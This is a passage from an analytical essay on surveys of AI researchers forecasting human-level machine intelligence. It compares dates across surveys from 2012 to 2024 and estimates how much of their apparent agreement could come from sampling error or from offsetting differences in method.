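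| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | late 2033 | 2024 | March 2020 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | mid-2020 | late 2022 | not by January 2022 |

A dash marks a question the researchers dropped because AI had already reached the milestone.

The 2016 Atari forecast was more than 13 years too late. The people surveyed in 2019 also expected too long a wait, since the achievement became public only about six months after they answered.

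Across all the milestones, however, the 2016 respondents had expected slightly too much progress. The probabilities they gave for reaching each milestone by January 2022 add up to an expected 3.92 milestones, and AI had reached two. The 2019 respondents expected 1.65 from their list, and AI had reached one. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison may also be unfair to the 2016 respondents because they forecast when milestones would become *feasible*, and some of the language milestones may have been feasible by 2022 without anyone having tested a system on them.

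Alexander scored the 2016 forecasts again in 2023. He counted six milestones that experts had expected too early and six too late, and most of the errors were small. This is a good result, because skilled forecasters should miss about equally often in each direction.

Others think experts have been too pessimistic. A contributor to *The case for AGI by 2030*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the 2023 respondents did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until 2025, though it could probably already do this when they answered. This suggests that some respondents didn't know what existing systems could do.

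Evidence from 2026 also suggests that experts are too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel is probably underestimating progress. METR's result in May had already come close to the panel's year-end forecast for software tasks. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Those executives know about unreleased systems, but they have a commercial interest in high expectations.

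If experts took full account of new evidence, they should move their estimates earlier about as often as later. ESPAI's HLMI date has moved earlier in all three rounds since 2016, as one would expect if respondents were slow to react to faster progress. But with only three revisions, all would go in the same direction a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

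## Could the agreement be a coincidence?

The early dates could resemble the later ones by chance, either because of who happened to answer a small survey (sampling error) or because differences between the surveys happened to cancel out.

### How far off could 29 answers be?

The most-cited authors, the closest early match to ESPAI's respondents, gave a median wait of 37 years in 2013. If these 29 people were a random sample from a much larger group, the likely gap between their median and the larger group's would depend on how much people in that group disagreed.

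Waits are lopsided, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. If those follow a bell curve, the waits have what statisticians call a lognormal distribution, and its spread, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the logarithms. In the 2023 ESPAI answers for a 50% chance of HLMI, Adamczewski gives 7, 20 and 50 years as the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles. On a bell curve the outer two are 2.07 standard deviations apart, so

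$$\sigma \approx \frac{\ln(50/7)}{2.07} \approx 0.95$$

The standard error of the median of $n$ answers, on the same logarithmic scale, is about

$$1.25 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = 1.25 \times \frac{0.95}{\sqrt{29}} \approx 0.22$$

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which means dividing and multiplying the wait by about 1.54. That gives a range of 24 to 57 years, or 2037 to 2070, which includes all four of ESPAI's published dates and the AGI group's 2040.

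The 2023 spread may be too narrow for the 2013 group. Müller and Bostrom report a mean of 2072 and a standard deviation of 110 years for the most-cited authors, which imply a spread between about 1.0 and 1.2. The table shows how much the spread affects the range. It also shows what the range would have been with as many respondents as ESPAI's HLMI question had in 2023.

| Spread | Basis | Range with 29 answers | Range with 1,714 answers |
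|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Less disagreement than in either survey | 2039–2066 | 2048–2052 |
| 0.95 | The 2023 answers | 2037–2070 | 2048–2052 |
| 1.2 | Upper estimate from the 2013 answers | 2034–2077 | 2047–2053 |

These ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat volunteers as a random sample. The lognormal shape is also an assumption, though anyone could check it against Müller and Bostrom's raw data.

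A large sample gives a precise median even when people disagree widely. Grace and colleagues note that the confidence band around their 2023 forecast is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people answered, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. Adamczewski worries that casual readers may miss this. He says a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire graph.

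Sampling error can't explain the fall between those two rounds. Grace and colleagues tested the fixed-probabilities answers and estimated the fall at 12.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

### Does noise make surveys agree?

When two groups' true medians are far apart, noise in small surveys can often keep a significance test from detecting the difference, but it seldom makes the survey medians almost the same. Suppose two populations in 2013 had true medians of 2040 and 2060, and someone surveyed 29 people from each. With a spread of 0.95, a standard significance test would detect the gap only about 43% of the time, but the two sample medians would be within five years of each other only about 7% of the time.

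A researcher would need around 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 20-year gap, and around 220 in each to detect the 10-year gap between 2040 and 2050. Of the seven early samples, only the 2012 AGI group had at least 70 people.

The early samples agree with one another about as well as chance would allow. On the logarithmic scale, their seven median waits have a standard deviation of 0.19. If the organisers had drawn all seven groups at random from a single population, sampling error alone would have produced about 0.21. So the differences between 2035 and 2050 need no special explanation. Nor are the medians suspiciously close together, as they might be if everyone had copied one date. (The samples shared some members, which makes this comparison rougher than it looks.)

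Sampling error is a poor explanation for the jump from the pooled 2040 to ESPAI's 2061. The pooled answers vary even more, with a spread of about 1.35 estimated from their mean, but there are 170 of them, so the range from sampling error is only 2034 to 2048. Most of the jump must come from differences between the surveys or from a change of opinion.

### Differences that could cancel out

The table lists the main differences between the 2012–13 survey, whose pooled median was 2040, and the ESPAI rounds. "Later" means the difference makes ESPAI's date later than it would otherwise be.

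| Difference | Direction | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder milestone | Later | 0–30 years | Guessed from answers to other questions |
| Few AGI researchers | Later | 8–10 years | Measured within the 2012–13 survey |
| Fixed-years question added | Later | 7 years | Measured in 2023 |
| Curves averaged | Earlier | 3 years | Measured in 2023 |
| Four venues added in 2023 | Almost none | 3 months | Measured in 2023 |
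| More researchers who studied in Asia | Earlier | 1–4 years per ten-point rise in their share | Gap measured, rise guessed |
| Researchers at leading AI companies missing | Later | 3 years | Guessed |
| Different kinds of volunteer | Unknown | Unknown | Not measured |
| Ten years pass without HLMI | Later | 4 years | Calculated from the 2012–13 medians |
| Progress in AI | Earlier | 13 years between 2022 and 2023 | Fall measured, cause inferred |

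Public predictions give a rough check on the figure for AGI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did, by about five years among the most optimistic people in each group and by at least 60 years among the least optimistic. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts the overall gap at roughly two decades and treats this as a likely upper limit on the bias. AGI conference attendees gave 42% of the answers in 2012–13, and 42% of 20 years is about eight years. Medians don't scale in exact proportion like this, but the result is close to the eight to ten years measured directly. Leaving the group out moves the date by the same amount whether enthusiasm or knowledge caused the gap.

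The effect of progress in AI is harder to determine than the table suggests. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 of 18 narrower tasks first included in 2016, although by 2023 their date for HLMI had moved earlier.

### Why the effects can't be separated

Take nine years for the AGI researchers and four for the change of calculation (seven years later, three earlier), and ignore the smaller effects. Write $m$ for the effect of the harder milestone and $p$ for the change in when researchers expected any fixed milestone. For the first ESPAI round,

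$$2061 = 2040 + 9 + 4 + m + p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m + p = 8$$

One equation is not enough to determine both $p$ and $m$, so the next table shows what $p$ would have to be, in years, for three values of $m$. A negative $p$ means that researchers had come to expect the same milestone sooner.

| Round | Published date | $p$ if $m = 0$ | $p$ if $m = 15$ | $p$ if $m = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | +8 | −7 | −22 |
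| 2022 | 2060 | +7 | −8 | −23 |
| 2023 | 2047 | −6 | −21 | −36 |
| 2024 | 2042 | −11 | −26 | −41 |

For 2016 and 2022, the direction of the change depends on the guess about the milestone. Researchers may have become more pessimistic by several years or more optimistic by over two decades. For 2023 and 2024, the change is towards earlier dates in every column, although the six-year change in the 2023 row is small enough that the ignored effects could cancel it. If $m$ is 15, opinion would have changed by 26 years even though the dates 2040 and 2042 nearly match.

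Adding the effects together is questionable because no single rule for carrying an effect from one survey to another fits both the choice of respondents and the form of the question. Leaving out the AGI group lengthened the pooled wait by a third, from about 27 years to about 36. If that effect is proportional, it amounts to only four or five years for a group that expects to wait 18 years. But the effect of the question's form was not proportional. The fixed-years form gave a wait 17 years longer than the fixed-probabilities form in both 2022 and 2023, even though the waits themselves had become much shorter.

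The ESPAI researchers could measure $m$ by giving a random half of their respondents the 2012–13 definition and the other half the ESPAI definition, with everything else the same. Müller and Bostrom suggested repeating their exact questionnaire in later years. No survey in the record has done either. The 2061 estimate from Toby Walsh's AI experts is some evidence that $m$ is small, but he surveyed different people in a different way.

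It would not be remarkable for the differences to roughly cancel out by chance. Suppose their net effect followed a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 years. It would then fall within seven years of zero, the distance between 2040 and 2047, about 27% of the time. The 20-year figure is invented, but it is small compared with some of the effects in the table.

There were also several chances to find a match. The 2023 and 2024 rounds matched the early dates, but the 2016 and 2022 rounds didn't. A series that falls from 2061 to 2042 has to pass through the late 2040s. If cancellation is the explanation, there is no reason to expect later rounds to keep matching, and two more five-year falls would bring the ESPAI date to 2032, earlier than any of the seven early medians.

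### How close is "similar"?

The 50% medians on AI Impacts' list agree or disagree depending on how much difference one allows. Between 2009 and 2024, 15 samples of specialists gave an unconditional 50% date, counting the 2024 ESPAI round and using the corrected date for the most-cited authors. Eight of these dates are between 2040 and 2050, and 14 are between 2035 and 2065. Someone who sees the dates first can easily choose a range that makes them agree.

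Predictions differ even more between groups of people. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* looked at public predictions made since 2000 and found that the median predictions of AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else spanned 70 years.

Individuals within one survey also disagree widely. Among ESPAI respondents in 2023, the 15th percentile estimate of the probability of HLMI within 20 years was 4% and the 85th was 75%. Few seem to have realised how unusual their views might be. Grace and colleagues report that, of 671 people who compared themselves with the typical AI researcher on this question, 44% said they disagreed "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

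Still, disagreement among researchers doesn't explain where the middle of their forecasts falls. Forecasts could be just as scattered around 2100 or 2200, as they are for FAOL, where published dates range from 2098 to 2164. If large groups of researchers keep putting the middle of their HLMI forecasts within a few decades of 2050, that needs an explanation.

The wording of the survey questions may produce the shared median. The LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* argues that most AI researchers don't have clear, self-consistent predictions. Adamczewski says in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided, because the answers depend so heavily on the wording. If so, a common median would show how people react to a phrase like "high-level machine intelligence", and a different phrase could move it by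 half a century.

But both estimates of the wait roughly halved between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. The median direct answer fell from 40 years to 20. The wait implied by past progress in respondents' own areas was about 36 years in 2016 and 19 years in a similar calculation by Grace and colleagues in 2023. That is hard to put down to chance, though a general rise in optimism could have shortened both.
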